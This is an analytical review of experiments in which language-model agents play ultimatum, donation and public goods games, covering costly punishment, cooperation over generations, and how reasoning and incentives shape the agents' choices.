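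Liu and colleagues found that asking the agents about emotion changed their choices. A model that merely repeats patterns in its training data would also punish more after a question about its feelings, because human writing is full of people who say they are angry and then retaliate. Contrary to the paper's argument, the result therefore does not rule out such repetition.

Changing the payoffs is a better test, because the memorised answer is then no longer the profitable one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with twelve small open models in the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of 100 points, and if the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third, giving up their own share to punish an unfair proposer.

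In the altered version, a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so it should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above. Offers of 33 and 37 are the most revealing because most people would accept them in the ordinary game, but here they give fewer points than rejection. Bin Tareaf presented each model with nine fixed offers between 10 and 50, twenty times each, under both sets of rules.

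Only one model, a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, put its limit in the right place. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games. Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was close to the human one, although it had shown no such limit in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf considers this a memorised boundary, but a model that compared the numbers only roughly might do the same.

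The other models mostly fit neither explanation. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Two models moved their limits in the wrong direction. A model's ability to identify the game when asked did not predict its behavior. Many small models, when they aren't repeating an experiment, seem not to respond to the payoffs at all.

These results only partly apply to third-party punishment, because the player who rejects an offer is the victim rather than an observer. In the altered game, rejecting a low offer is also profitable, so it no longer shows a willingness to pay to punish. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The success of just one model suggests, but only weakly, that reasoning training helps a model respond to payoffs.

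Superficial changes to a prompt sometimes affect how agents play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests four names for the same sanction in a public goods game, including "fee" and "punishment", and attributes the sanction's effect on contributions to its cost, not its name. But when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Shirado always listed punishment first, so its position may partly explain some of their high punishment rates.

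None of these studies changed the third-party game so that punishing, the familiar answer, would be wrong. For example, Carl could have done two-thirds of the work, which would make it fair for him to keep 20 of the 30 points. An agent that still punished him would be reacting to the unequal numbers without considering who had earned the points. Or punishing Carl could also take away Ben's 12 points, so an agent that punished him would be harming the person it was supposed to defend.

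## Costly punishment in a donation game played over generations

The third-party games don't show whether punishment makes anyone behave better. Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game over ten generations, and in one version donors could pay to punish. This option seemed to help groups of agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, greatly harmed groups using Gemini 1.5 Flash, and made little difference to groups using GPT-4o. All three models came out in 2024.

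### How a generation works

Each generation has 12 agents running on the same model. They read the rules, and each new agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy. The group then plays 12 rounds, in which donors can give away any share of their units. Because gifts double in value and agents keep their units from round to round, small differences in generosity grow into large differences in wealth. The table shows the average holding after 12 rounds if every donor always gives the same share. Vallinder and Hughes state only the last figure, and the others follow from their rules.

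| Share given by every donor | Average units at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

The six agents with the most units survive and keep their strategies, and six new agents replace the others. The new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores in their instructions, and must modify this "advice" to create their own strategies. A new agent can therefore inherit a rule for dealing with free riders. Recipients in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent is a recipient in the last round of one game. Survival depends on an agent's average score across the two games.

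Vallinder and Hughes say that no agent ever meets the same partner twice. This can't be quite right, since each agent plays 12 rounds and has only 11 possible partners. The error probably doesn't matter much, because donors normally have no record of their own earlier dealings with the recipient.

### One round, with and without punishment

In Vallinder and Hughes's sample prompt, a donor in round 4, here called Anna, has 74 units and the recipient, Carl, has 56. She learns that Carl gave 60% of his units to Ben in round 3, that Ben gave 50% to a fourth player in round 2, and that the fourth player gave 50% to a fifth in round 1. She learns nothing else about Carl's past. If Carl had refused Ben, the information about Ben would help her decide whether the refusal was fair.

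Suppose Anna follows a strategy that a Claude agent used in the tenth generation. The strategy takes a weighted average of the three gifts, with 76% of the weight on Carl's, and adds 19 percentage points. Anna gives 76.6% of her units, or about 57, and Carl receives 113. If Carl had given Ben nothing, Anna would give only about a quarter of her units, and Carl would receive about 40. Refusing would cost Carl more than 70 units in the next round, at no cost to Anna.

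In the punishment version, Anna can also spend units to destroy twice as many of Carl's. If she spends 10, Carl loses 20. The group is 30 units poorer, whereas a gift of 10 would have made it 10 units richer. One punishment therefore cancels the gains from three gifts of the same size. An early punishment does even more damage because the lost units can no longer multiply through later gifts.

Anna may have a selfish reason to punish Carl, since survival depends on rank. By spending 10 units, she loses 10 relative to the other agents but gains 10 relative to Carl. If the two are competing for the last surviving place, this can be worth doing even when Carl has been generous. The instructions also remind agents that others may punish them.

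### What happened to the three models

Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times per model. They published the results as graphs, which show the following pattern.

| Model | Final resources without punishment | Final resources with punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rise over the generations, into the thousands | Rise further, and in more of the runs | 0.06% |
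| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reach the hundreds, with no lasting rise | Stay in the tens | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Stay in the tens and fall slightly | Stay in the tens | 1.65% |

In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the two researchers, the host put Claude's total without punishment at 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a few hundred. Claude's total corresponds to everyone giving roughly three-quarters of their units, and Gemini's to everyone giving roughly half. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

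The published strategies help explain this gap. A group of copies of the Claude strategy above would start by giving 62%. Because each donor adds 19 points to what it has seen, gifts would reach the strategy's upper limit of 89% within a few rounds. One GPT-4o strategy from the tenth generation starts at 6% and goes down by 4 points if any donor in the history gave less than 25%, but never below 6%. A group of its copies would stay at 6% throughout and finish with about 15 units each. Punishment could do little for such a group, because it has almost no generous members to protect from free riders.

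### Four punishments and a thousand

Each model's five runs contain 7,200 encounters in total, so the percentages in the table correspond to about 4 punishments by Claude agents, 119 by GPT-4o agents and 1,029 by Gemini agents.

Four punishments can't have made the Claude groups richer by taking units from free riders. The threat of punishment might have made them richer, as it did for Fehr and Gächter's students, but those students had seen people punish, and most Claude agents never encountered it. The warning that others may punish could also have led the model to write more generous strategies from the start. The gain could also be due to chance, because runs of the same model differed so much. Vallinder and Hughes call Claude's gain substantial in one place and say in another that punishment "appears to somewhat increase" resources. Running the game with the warning but without the option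 to punish would show whether the warning alone is enough to produce the gain.

The damage in the Gemini groups is easier to explain. Each agent is the donor six times in a game, and Gemini's donors punished in one encounter out of seven, so each agent punished nearly once per game on average. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that these agents punished too much. They do not report how many units the agents spent on punishment or whether the targets were free riders, so the agents may have spent too many units punishing free riders, or they may have punished the wrong agents.

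One possible reason is that Gemini's strategies are vague. They call for "punishing inconsistent unfairness" or "penalizing unfairness", but don't specify what counts as unfair or how large the penalty should be. Claude's strategies specify both, down to the percentage. An agent with a vague rule has to interpret it at every decision, and may often find unfairness. This is only a guess, because none of the published strategies mentions paying to punish, and "punishing" in them seems to refer to giving less.

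Agents can follow a clear punishment rule. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned agents a rule for a game about choosing cheap or expensive meals, and the agents punished the intended targets with high accuracy. The different outcomes for Claude and Gemini may therefore depend more on the rules their agents write than on how well the agents follow them.

More recent results suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash is not the only model in which the option to punish can reduce cooperation. In 2026, Bin Tareaf gave small open models this option in a public goods game. In a typical model, agents paid for punishment in 97% of runs. He could compare nine models with and without the option, and in four of them it lowered final-round contributions, by as much as 53% of what agents had to spend. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, but some of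 that spending may have been a response to falling contributions, so punishment may not have caused the whole decline. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and having the option did not change their contributions.

### Different runs of the same model

Without punishment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced cooperative communities in only three of the five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes write that it "reliably generates cooperative communities". Agents in those three runs gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group inevitably ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

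A threshold is plausible, since many of the strategies base their gifts on what others have given. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and the gap between success and failure is only three percentage points. They also plotted ten more runs of Claude with the same settings, which could have tested the idea, but did not report those runs' first-generation donations. With punishment available, more of the Claude runs improved, though they still varied widely.

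Several Gemini runs without punishment showed rising cooperation that then collapsed. GPT-4o was the most consistent, declining slightly in all five.

In the interview, Vallinder also described testing a mixed group. It began with four agents from each model, and each later generation received two new agents from each. The group did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and its resources declined a little over time. Vallinder thinks GPT-4o agents at first took advantage of the more generous ones, which then learned to give less. He also found it hard to make GPT-4o more generous with hints about future rewards. Giving all the agents cooperative personalities worked much better, but the group still did not improve from one generation to the next.

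### Could the agents foresee the end?

The game always stops after 12 rounds. If self-interested agents knew this, they would not give. The instructions mention a final round without specifying when it comes, so a good reputation stays valuable as long as another round is likely enough.

The strategies suggest that the agents did not know when the game would end. One Claude strategy in the tenth generation changes course after round 15, but the game ends before then. Under another, the agent would give 7 points more in the last 14% of rounds, although a self-interested agent should give less near the end.

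Knowing when a game will end might not make much difference to some newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 well-known games. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of fixed-length repeated games. Google's newest models cooperated until nobody could retaliate any more, and then always defected.

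### A record that nobody can dispute

The program tells donors how much others gave, so the information is always accurate. This makes cooperation easier than in a market where agents had to rely on each other's reports, which could be false. One question Vallinder and Hughes leave for future work is what would happen if recipients could write reviews of donors. Zhu and colleagues later tested something similar, though not over generations.

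The record is accurate but short, with one gift by the recipient and at most two by other players. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information that would let agents tell a justified refusal from free riding. When they cut the record to the recipient's own last gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the gains among Gemini agents disappeared.

This could mean that agents used the longer record to judge refusals fairly, or that they used it to estimate how generous the group was in general. The second explanation looks more likely for Claude, because Hughes said in the interview that in preliminary experiments the model gave just as little to recipients who had refused a free rider as to those who had simply been selfish. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was applying something close to image scoring, and its groups cooperated without solving the scoring dilemma.

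### Selection or rewriting?

Donations could rise over the generations even if generous agents were no more likely to survive, because Claude might make each strategy a little more generous whenever it rewrites one. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility. In Claude's best run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in GPT-4o's best run they were often less generous.

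In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out that the design cannot rule this out, and they controlled for it in their own experiment. Their agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for money. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the most profitable agents. The control condition had no money, and the program removed and copied agents at random. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses the same principle to study how language models rewrite computer programs.

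In the market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds, compared with a rise from 38% to 67% in the control. The rise in the control could be due to chance, as there were only ten runs, but if it is real, rewriting alone produced about half of the improvement. Selection clearly had an effect too, because in a second market, which charged agents for the length of their answers, accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting seemed to raise it.

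The evidence for selection in the donation game is weaker. In six of the ten generations in Claude's best run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. The same was true of two generations in GPT-4o's best run. In a short version of the paper, presented at a 2025 conference on multi-agent systems, Vallinder and Hughes state that more generous Claude agents were more likely to survive. In the full paper they call the effect "quite weak", which seems fairer. Six generations out of ten is not far from what chance would produce, and the best run is the one most likely to show a favourable pattern.

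However, new agents see the survivors' scores, so a model might make its strategy more generous because it infers that generosity leads to higher scores, rather than out of blind bias. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs and hiding the scores in others could separate these explanations.

The objection applies less to the comparison between games with and without punishment, because the same model rewrites the strategies in both. The extra instructions about punishment could still have changed how Claude rewrites them. Gemini's losses don't depend on this question, because its agents destroyed units directly each time they punished.

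### Newer models

Vallinder and Hughes tested three models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. They published their code and invited others to run it with newer models, but there is no known rerun of this donation game with models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest equivalent is *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models write complete strategies, which run as programs and compete over generations. Cooperative strategies had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This suggests that cooperation over generations is not unique to Claude, but it doesn't show how newer models would use costly punishment.

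The 2024 ranking of the three models is a poor predictor of how cooperative their successors are. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models, at 71.5%.

Group size may also matter. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), successful strategies spread by imitation in three games other than the donation game. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and average earnings collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two. Vallinder and Hughes tested only groups of 12, so the Claude groups' success might not carry over to larger groups.

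## A public goods game in which agents choose whether to allow sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had each agent choose every round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group where nobody could. Agents could therefore opt out of being punished, unlike donors in Vallinder and Hughes's punishment game.

The design comes from a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). Over time, participants moved towards the group with sanctions, even if they initially preferred the one without.

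### How a round works

Seven agents, all copies of one model, play 15 rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. Each agent chooses the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its own group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.
3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group see what the others in the group contributed and can spend these tokens on them. A reward token costs the sender 1 and gives the recipient 1. A punishment token also costs 1, but takes 3 from the recipient.

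Agents keep whatever they don't spend, so an agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = (20 − *c*) + 1.6 × *C*/*n* + 20 − *s* + *r* − 3*p*.

Here *c* is the agent's own contribution, *C* is the total contribution in its group and *n* is the number of members. The agent spends *s* tokens on sanctions and receives *r* reward tokens and *p* punishment tokens. In the sanction-free group, *s*, *r* and *p* are always zero. Each agent earns 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

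The program reshuffles the agents' labels every round, so no agent can build a reputation. Punishment can still deter low contributions, because members see who contributed little in the current round and the offender's own record shows that others punished it.

### What it takes to deter a free rider

Suppose all seven agents have joined the sanctioning group and six of them contribute everything. Each token that Carl contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to him. By keeping all 20, he gains

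20 × (1 − 1.6/7) ≈ 15.4 tokens.

Five punishment tokens would take 15 from Carl, just too little to make free riding unprofitable. Six would take 18, which is enough, so the other members can do it by spending one token each. If Carl then contributes everything in the next round, each of them receives about 4.6 tokens more. But Anna receives the same 4.6 tokens if she leaves the punishing to others. If she has to provide all six tokens herself, she needs two rounds of Carl's contributions to recover them.

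Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile. If each agent gives three reward tokens to every other contributor, Carl loses 18 tokens by free riding, again more than he gains. These rewards cost the group nothing overall, because each one moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys four. But members have to keep paying rewards even when everyone contributes. An agent that contributes and collects rewards but gives none saves 18 tokens a round, which is more than it could gain by free riding on the pool.

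The rules also contain a loophole for an agent that is alone in a group, which gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes. If the other six are all free riding in one group, the seventh can move to the empty group, contribute everything and earn 52 instead of 40. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe universal free riding as the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Under the rules as stated, universal free riding isn't an equilibrium when all seven are in the same group. In round 14, one agent using OpenAI's o1-preview worked out the payoff for a lone member. The move only works if no other agent makes it at the same time, which may be unlikely among copies of one model.

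### Which models contributed

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game between January and March 2025 with four chat models and three reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The human figures are from the 2006 experiment, as reported by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and the share of humans choosing sanctions is for the final rounds.

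| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free riding | Punishment tokens per reward token | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | 92.9% | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
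| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The researchers sort the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

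- **Increasingly cooperative:** The four chat models raised their contributions and kept them up. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.
- **Increasingly defecting:** o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group.
- **No change:** o3-mini at low and medium effort kept to a fixed amount. One medium-effort agent gave exactly 10 tokens in every round, including the last, and explained that everyone else had been giving 10 too.
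- **Unstable:** o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between contributing and free riding.

The last pattern has the least evidence. The researchers ran every other configuration five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort. A run of o1-preview cost about $55, compared with 28 cents for Llama. The seven agents in a run react to each other, so one run is closer to a single observation than to seven. Another run of either model might have settled into a different pattern.

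One o1-preview agent began in the sanctioning group and left in round 4, explaining that free riding in the other group guaranteed it 40 tokens. It came back in round 8 and earned 66 tokens in round 9, when other members sent it 19 reward tokens. In a later round, it wrote that it would contribute all 20 tokens but contributed 10.

### Rewards instead of punishment

The models differed from people more in how they sanctioned than in how much they contributed. People used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, while every model used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o hardly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, and suggest that they may simply favour positive interactions.

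The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because groups could reward contributors in any round but the chat models had no free riders to punish, by the researchers' definition. This doesn't fully explain why the models used more rewards than punishments. People also contributed nearly everything and still punished more than they rewarded, and the reasoning models used more rewards even though some of their groups had plenty of free riders.

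Punishment can still be substantial when the ratio is low. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, so without punishment the average payoff should be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For Llama this gives 51.2 tokens, but its agents earned 46.8. If punishment accounts for the whole difference, it reduced payoffs by roughly 4 tokens per agent per round, more than a third of what the groups gained by contributing. Each agent would then have spent about one token per round on punishment and, at the reported ratio, about 18 of its 20 sanctioning tokens on rewards.

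The same calculation explains why GPT-4o had the highest payoff despite contributing 5 tokens less than Llama. GPT-4o's payoff is almost exactly what the contributions alone would give. In the one run of o3-mini at high effort, punishment seems to have cost more than 10 tokens per agent per round. The agents in that run earned 37 tokens on average, but would have earned 40 if they had neither contributed nor punished.

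It is less clear whether sanctions kept anyone contributing. The researchers report no runs in which the sanctioning group was unavailable, so we don't know what Llama or GPT-4o would have contributed without it. Their tests of other settings suggest that punishment was not essential for Llama. Its agents still contributed 94% of their endowment when a punishment token took away only 1 token instead of 3, and 92% when each punishment token cost 3 tokens to send. Each figure comes from a single run. Rewards also kept their normal value in these tests, so the prospect of receiving them may still have encouraged contributions.

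Llama's explanations fit this. An agent that contributed everything in round 6 wrote that doing so might influence how others assigned rewards and punishments. In another round, an agent wrote that nobody had used punishment yet but that it was crucial for dealing with future free riders. When contributions were equal, agents typically rewarded everyone equally, which left nobody richer or poorer.

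### Do reasoning models free ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation, and that their reasoning leads them to choices that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. All four chat models contributed more than any reasoning model. But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI, while the chat models came from three companies, and no model was tested both with and without reasoning. The difference could therefore come from something else in how OpenAI trained its reasoning models.

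The three o3-mini settings come closest to varying reasoning alone. As reasoning effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while payoffs fell from 43.7 to 37.0. More reasoning seems to have made o3-mini contribute more but also punish more, though the evidence is weak because the high-effort figure comes from one run.

The clearest free rider was o1-mini. One of its agents joined the sanctioning group in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, half of what it had. By its own account, it finished with about −10.7 tokens because other members had punished it. It then moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing, and in round 6 it still gave that punishment as a reason to stay away from the sanctioning group. Free riding was its best choice in the sanction-free group, but it might not have moved there if the others had punished it less harshly.

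The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. When explaining contributions, agents from the cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of cases, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. O1-mini justified free riding in 28.3% of cases, while the cooperative models almost never did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between social motives and self-interest.

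But both groups said they wanted to maximise payoffs in about 94% of their explanations for choosing a group. Llama's agents often wrote that contributing everything would increase their own earnings, although an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes unless rewards make up the difference. The cooperative models may therefore have valued their own payoffs as much as o1-mini did, but either expected better responses from others or miscalculated the return.

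### Same model, more steps

Li and Shirado provide better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of their one-round public goods games, but in only 33% when they had it work through 15 sub-questions before deciding. When they instead asked it to reconsider its first decision, cooperation fell by 58%. They used the same model throughout, so differences in training cannot explain the drop.

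The steps may have given GPT-4o an instruction to be selfish as well as time to think, though. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". In the game with sanctions, GPT-4o also wrote down its reasons before each contribution, but it never free rode. The content of a model's reasoning therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

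Li and Shirado also compared ready-made chat and reasoning models in the same public goods game, and the effect of reasoning varied widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials and its reasoning version in 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials with extended thinking off and 93 with it on. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 trials, although it is a chat model. In the longer game with sanctions, DeepSeek-V3 gave 14 of its 20 tokens on average, so a model's behavior in one game is a poor guide to how it will play another.

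A third comparison, in *The Memory Curse* (2026), tests open models with and without reasoning in a public goods game and varies how much of the game's history they can recall. Average rewards apparently range from 1.00 if nobody contributes to 1.50 if everyone does. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models usually earned slightly less with reasoning than without, by 0.17 at most. The length of the history made a larger difference. Without reasoning, the bigger GPT-OSS model earned 1.43 with the shortest history and 1.04 with the longest. Llama 3.3 70B earned the full 1.50 in every condition except reasoning without any history, where it earned 1.01.

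These results make it unlikely that reasoning has a general effect on cooperation, at least one of a fixed size. Reasoning sometimes destroys cooperation in a one-round game or at the start of a longer one, when a model has no evidence that others will contribute. Reasoning made no difference to Llama's cooperation once Llama could see that its copies had been contributing.

### Free riding or following incentives?

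Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In their donation game, some reasoning models helped others when public gossip made a good reputation valuable and stopped when it did not. On this view, the reasoning models in the public goods game withheld contributions because they had no reason to contribute, not because they were averse to cooperating. Nobody could build a reputation, and any agent could avoid punishment by joining the other group.

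The two papers disagree more about the remedy than about how models behave. A model that follows its incentives will free ride whenever doing so earns it more, which is what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are worried about. If Zhu and colleagues are right, changing the rules so that cooperation earns more should be enough to make reasoning models cooperate. If the problem lies in the models, developers would have to train them to be more cooperative, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend.

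Neither experiment settles this. Zhu and colleagues varied the incentives but also told their agents to be self-interested. Their results show that some reasoning models can find and follow a selfish reason to cooperate, but not what the models would do without that instruction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, but their prompts showed each agent its total earnings and its rank in past rounds, and asked it to reason deeply about the best strategy. A reasoning model could easily infer from this that it should try to win.

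In theory, an agent that follows its incentives should contribute in the sanctioning group if it expects the others to punish free riding hard enough. It should contribute nothing in the sanction-free group unless it is alone or expects its contribution to lead others to contribute. The o1-mini agent's explanations fit this fairly well. However, when the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which gives contributors a higher return on each token, o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% to 7% of its tokens. They also fell, to 20%, when the multiplier was 1.2. The researchers ran each change only once, so this could be noise, but one would not expect a model that tracks its incentives closely to contribute less when the multiplier rises.

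The description of the game seems to matter too. In another single run, the researchers kept the payoffs the same but presented the game as a community project with "independent" and "accountable" groups. O1-mini free rode in 46% of its decisions instead of 69%, though it joined the sanctioning group no more often. Llama contributed as much as before.

### What newer models do

Results from models released since then partly support Zhu and colleagues. In the main experiments of *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that followed a fixed rule. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, and exploited it the rest of the time.

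The older chat models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated much more with the generous partner than with the extortionate one. The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, based their decisions more narrowly on how the partner played and on what the researchers had told them about its reputation. This fits the view that reasoning models respond to incentives, but it does not show that they cooperate more than chat models. As de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety tuning, any of which might account for the change. In the last round, some reasoning models kept cooperating and others regularly defected.

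*CoopEval* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that chat models cooperate by default. It tested current models in four social dilemmas and found that they nearly always defected when nothing encouraged cooperation, including two models without reasoning, one Gemini and one Qwen. GPT-4o was more cooperative, but it died out in a simulated population that shifted towards whatever earned most. The generosity of chat models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may therefore be typical of certain models from 2024 rather than of chat models in general. Affonso's comparison found that newer OpenAI models were less cooperative than older ones while newer Google models were more so, which also suggests that reasoning is only one of several influences.

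A different kind of game produced almost the opposite result. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units for a common fund, or 20 units each if they contributed equally. If they failed, a disaster would destroy everyone's remaining units with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100%. Meeting the target leaves the group better off on average only when that probability is above 50%.

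Four of the five models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 without reasoning, contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four models also contributed when there was no risk and every contribution was lost. In answer to separate questions, several models correctly identified which option would pay more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, once the prompt stated a selfish goal, gave little at low risk and its share at high risk.

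Replacing moral language such as "disaster" with neutral terms made no real difference to the models' behaviour, but telling them that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions when there was no risk. Zhu and colleagues gave an instruction of this kind and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not, so part of the difference between their results on reasoning may come from the instruction rather than the game.

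Huynh and colleagues also warn against treating cooperation among copies of one model as evidence that the model responds to others. If every copy gives an equal share out of habit, the group looks the same as one whose members are cooperating strategically. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama contributed nearly the same amount whatever the multiplier or the strength of punishment, which could well be such a habit. Testing this requires putting the model in a group with others that behave differently.

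### When chat and reasoning models play together

Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, in groups of four agents that played ten rounds of a public goods game without sanctions. They ran each mix of the two models 100 times. In the prompt, they told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain.

Groups of only GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of only o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o agents began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 agents 20%. GPT-4o agents then contributed less and o1 agents somewhat more, until the group as a whole cooperated less than half the time. The GPT-4o agents evidently adjusted to free riding rather than following a fixed habit.

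In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall, and o1 agents did worse among other o1 agents than among GPT-4o agents. A user who wants the highest payoff in a mixed group would therefore choose o1, although all users would be better off if none of them chose it.

When a group needs to reach a target, small deviations can matter as much as outright free riding. In Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group fail if the other members had given exactly their share, but groups whose members had given more could still reach the target.

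Sanctions might have protected the GPT-4o agents from o1, but nobody has tested this pairing with the option to punish. GPT-4o rarely punished in the game with sanctions, and in Li and Shirado's one-round test it seldom punished a partner who had given it nothing. It might instead use rewards to get free riders to contribute, but that would work only if it withheld rewards from agents that contributed nothing and o1 detected the pattern.

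## Punishing contributors, punishers and those who do not punish

Punishment deters free riding only if free riders receive more of it than contributors do. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and showed that in some human groups free riders do not receive more punishment than contributors.

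### Where people punish contributors

The game was the same as in Fehr and Gächter's partner treatment, except for the cost of punishment. Each punishment point cost the sender 1 token and took 3 from the target, and a player could give each of the others up to ten points. Players did not learn who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in every city. Antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who gave more than they did, varied far more between cities. It was rare in some, while in others it was as harsh as the punishment of those who gave less. The table shows average contributions in seven of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

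| City | Without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of them the increase met only a weak statistical standard. In the other five it made no reliable difference. Contributors get back 0.4 tokens from the pool for each token they put in, so they lose 0.6. Contributing is still the better choice if free riders lose enough more to punishment than contributors do to outweigh that loss. If both lose the same amount, contributing costs as much as before and punishment only makes everyone poorer. Across the cities, antisocial punishment and average contributions were correlated at −0.90.

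Revenge probably explains much of this behaviour. Players who received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next, a pattern that was very clear in seven cities. Because punishers were anonymous, free riders who wanted to retaliate had to guess who had punished them, and high contributors were the most likely to have done so.

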